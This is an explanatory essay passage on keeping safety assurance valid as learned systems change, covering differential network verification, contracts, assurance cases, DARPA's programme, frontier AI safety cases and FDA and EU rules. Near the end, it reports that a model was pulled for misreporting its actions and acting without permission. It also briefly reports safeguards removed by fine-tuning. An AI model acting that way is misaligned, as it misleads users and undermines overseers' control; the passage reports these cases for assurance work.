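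Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, track the difference through the whole network in this way. If a connection has weight w and input x in the old network, and w′ and x′ in the new one, then

w′x′ − wx = w′(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)x.

The verifier has a bound on x′ − x from the previous layer, and w′ − w is the change in the weight. Applying a ReLU to two values never increases the difference between them. If the final bound is too loose, the tool splits the range of the input that most affects the difference. Two identical networks make a good test because this method can show that their outputs don't differ, which bounding each network separately usually can't.

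*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gets tighter bounds by carrying formulas instead of ranges forward through the network. It pairs the units of the two networks, so corresponding layers must be the same size. *DiffRNN* (2020) extends the idea to recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next.

For updates that change only the last layer, a common form of fine-tuning, Ugare and colleagues derive how large a change the old case list can tolerate. For a requirement on a single output, the condition is

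δ ≤ m/η,

where m is the margin in the old proof, η is the greatest length of the list of values entering the last layer, and δ is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. With m at 0.3 and η at 10, δ can be up to 0.03. A hundred weights could each change by 0.003.

A proof can also cover updates before they happen. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, replace each weight with a range, such as 0.48 to 0.52 in place of 0.50, and verify the network for all weights in those ranges. An update that stays within the ranges needs no new proof. Wider ranges allow larger updates but loosen the bounds on the network's output, and at some point the proof fails.

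All these comparisons give both networks the same input. In a car, a controller that brakes slightly less brings the car closer to the obstacle, so its next input is different. Braking 0.2 m/s² less for 5 seconds moves the car 2.5 metres further, before the new inputs have any effect. Engineers can account for this by letting the command vary by up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction at every step of the reachable-set calculation. If the proof succeeds with this variation, it covers every later controller that stays within 0.2 m/s² of the old one throughout the reachable set.

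A more basic problem is that manufacturers usually retrain a network to change its behaviour. If they retrain a camera network to work in fog, its outputs on foggy images have to differ greatly from the old network's. Differential verification is therefore most useful for updates that aren't supposed to change behaviour, such as rounding the weights to fit a cheaper chip.

For a camera network, there is usually no proof to reuse, only test results, and a test campaign without failures on the old network gives no bound for the new one. Engineers can still save some work by running the new network on the images stored from that campaign. If it leads to exactly the same commands throughout a run, the simulated car would have behaved the same way, so the run counts for the new network too. Engineers then simulate only the remaining runs. This requires a simulator that repeats runs exactly, unlike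 the one in the GoMentum experiment. It also requires that the manufacturer did not use those scenes for retraining; otherwise, the new network may do better on them than on new scenes.

### Checking only the part that changed

Contracts limit the work in a different way, by letting the manufacturer recheck only the component that changed. In the ScenicProver example, perception met its contract with a probability of at least 95.59% and the brakes with at least 99%. If the manufacturer retrains the perception network and new tests give a bound of 97%, the bound for the car becomes 97 + 99 − 100, or 96%. The manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the proofs about the filter and the controller.

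A proved contract covers every input that its assumption allows, so it still holds after any change elsewhere in the system that keeps the inputs within that assumption. A tested contract is more fragile, because its probability is an average over the situations in the test. Suppose a camera is right 99% of the time when the gap is over 30 metres and 90% of the time when it is shorter. With a cautious controller, 90% of situations have the longer gap, and the camera is right 98.1% of the time. If an update makes the controller follow more closely, so that only 50% of situations have the longer gap, the camera is right 94.5% of the time. Its error rate almost triples, from 1.9% to 5.5%, although the camera itself has not changed.

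A change can also affect something the contract leaves out. A larger network that makes equally accurate estimates but takes 0.1 seconds longer still meets a contract about accuracy, even though a car travelling at 80 km/h would start braking 2.2 metres later. Retraining can change what a network's internal values mean, so engineers would have to rebuild a guard like TaxiNet's.

Before reusing a result after an update, engineers have to work out how the update affects the inputs of every other component, because in a closed loop each component eventually affects all the others. Proofs often still hold after the update, but probabilities estimated from tests seldom do unless the engineers can show that the mix of situations has stayed the same.

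### What DARPA's programme demonstrated

DARPA set up the Assured Autonomy programme to make continual assurance practical, and its research teams built tools for several parts of it. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021) describes tools that analyse a system by proof and simulation during design, detect anomalies in operation and recover from them, and assemble the evidence into assurance cases. The researchers concentrated on air, land and underwater vehicles.

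One team from Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota worked on aircraft. For its first demonstration, the team used Boeing's Deep Taxi autonomy platform and simulated a defect in a learned component. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the run-time monitoring system intervened and maintained safety.

This shows that the design can work, but the portal's account does not give the number of trials, missed interventions or false alarms. The demonstration also covers only part of continual assurance. A monitor that catches a defective component limits the damage from a bad update, but engineers still need evidence that the next version is good. The team's plans for limiting how components adapt during operation, and for assurance cases that software can check, are more relevant to that problem.

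In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) credit the programme with advances in formal methods and run-time monitoring. They add that researchers will struggle to identify the remaining gaps systematically unless they work out how these methods fit into ordinary systems engineering, from development to maintenance. They also think there is no framework for comparing how thorough and effective assurance techniques for machine learning are.

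### Assurance cases that change with the system

An assurance case can help with updates if it records which evidence depends on which component. When the manufacturer retrains the camera network, software can flag the perception tests, the guard's settings and every conclusion that relies on them. The supplier's brake tests remain valid. Engineers still have to record the dependencies correctly, including the indirect ones that run through the closed loop.

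Operating data can undermine an assurance case even when nobody has changed the system. Suppose the case includes a claim that the camera misses at most 1% of obstacles, and the fleet then records 30 misses in 2,000 checked detections. If the claim were true, 30 or more misses would occur only about 2% of the time, so the engineers should withdraw the claim or limit it to certain conditions. Run-time verification can react to such figures within one journey, whereas engineers maintaining an assurance case collect them from a whole fleet and may redesign the system in response. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls such measures safety performance indicators.

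Researchers have proposed the same approach for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and recommends safety cases, another name for assurance cases, as one way to do so. Later that year, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed software that partly automates revising these cases as a model or its surroundings change. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan define a safety case as applying to a given context. Giving a chatbot access to a company's email changes that context even if the model's weights stay the same.

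OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, extends the idea to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

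卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that someone else looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI must immediately start a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs. The safety case is therefore provisional, much as DARPA intended safety cases for vehicles to be.

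A training run is an extreme example of a changing system because the model changes at every step. Much of the safety case therefore has to rest on the model's surroundings, such as the sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the model can reach. But a sandbox that contained an early version may not contain a more capable one, so the evidence that it works can become outdated even if nobody has altered it. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends attacking the sandbox with versions of the model saved during training, which is a sensible way to update the evidence. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

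Good results for one version of a system are weak evidence about the next. The blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. A safety case that reused the predecessor's results would have overstated the new model's honesty and understated its likelihood of acting without permission.

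### Rules for changed systems

Regulators also have to decide when an update needs a new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-based medical devices seek approval for future changes in advance. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, assesses their benefits and risks, and describes the data, retraining method, tests and release procedure for each. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. The manufacturer does not release updates that fail the agreed tests, and it needs a new application for any significant change outside the plan.

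The evidence is mostly test results measured against criteria fixed in advance. For a network that reads X-rays, the plan might require it to find at least 92% of the tumours in 500 images. A network with a true detection rate of 90% would pass by luck about 7.5% of the time. If the manufacturer trained 20 such networks and tested each on fresh images, there would be roughly a four in five chance that at least one would pass. A plan therefore also has to control how many candidates the manufacturer tests and how often it reuses the test images.

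The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count. The provider has to describe those changes in its technical documentation and explain how the system will remain compliant, with evidence on matters such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle-approval rules.

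A manufacturer could submit a differential bound as evidence under either system, but neither requires one. Both give manufacturers a reason to predict their updates. This is easier for a scanner network that needs new images every year than for a general model whose next abilities nobody can predict.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Computing power is easy to measure but has little to do with safety. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

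OpenAI's own rules are based on the effects of a change. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company handles severe risks under EU and Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. For its most capable models, it must also consider at least every six months whether the report needs an update. A rule based on effects is better suited to safety, but someone must test the changed model to find out whether the rule applies.

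### Comparing the cost with a fresh start

Two teams could test whether continual assurance takes less effort than starting again by working through the update history of one system, such as 20 successive releases of a driving system. One team would assure every release from scratch, while the other would keep whatever proofs, contracts and test results its methods allowed. Both would record their computing time, days on the test track and hours of work, including the time spent writing contracts and recording dependencies.

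Faster verifiers alone would save little money. If a proof takes 24 hours on a computer that rents for $1.20 an hour, a speed-up of 2.4 saves 14 hours, or about $17. The main expenses are track tests and engineers' time. Suppose starting afresh takes 100 working days per release, while reusing earlier work takes 40 days per release after 300 days of preparation. Reuse then breaks even at the fifth release, so a manufacturer that replaces the whole system after three releases would lose money.

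The comparison also has to count wrong approvals. The organisers could plant harmful updates among the releases, such as a network that meets its contract but responds a tenth of a second late. If the team that reuses evidence approves updates that the other team rejects, it has saved money by skipping necessary work. If a team wrongly approved none of about 300 planted updates, its wrong-approval rate would be below 1% at 95% confidence, provided the planted faults resemble those that real updates introduce. The organisers should report fine-tuned and fully retrained components separately, because IVAN's results suggest that reuse could save money on fine-tuned components but raise costs for retrained ones.
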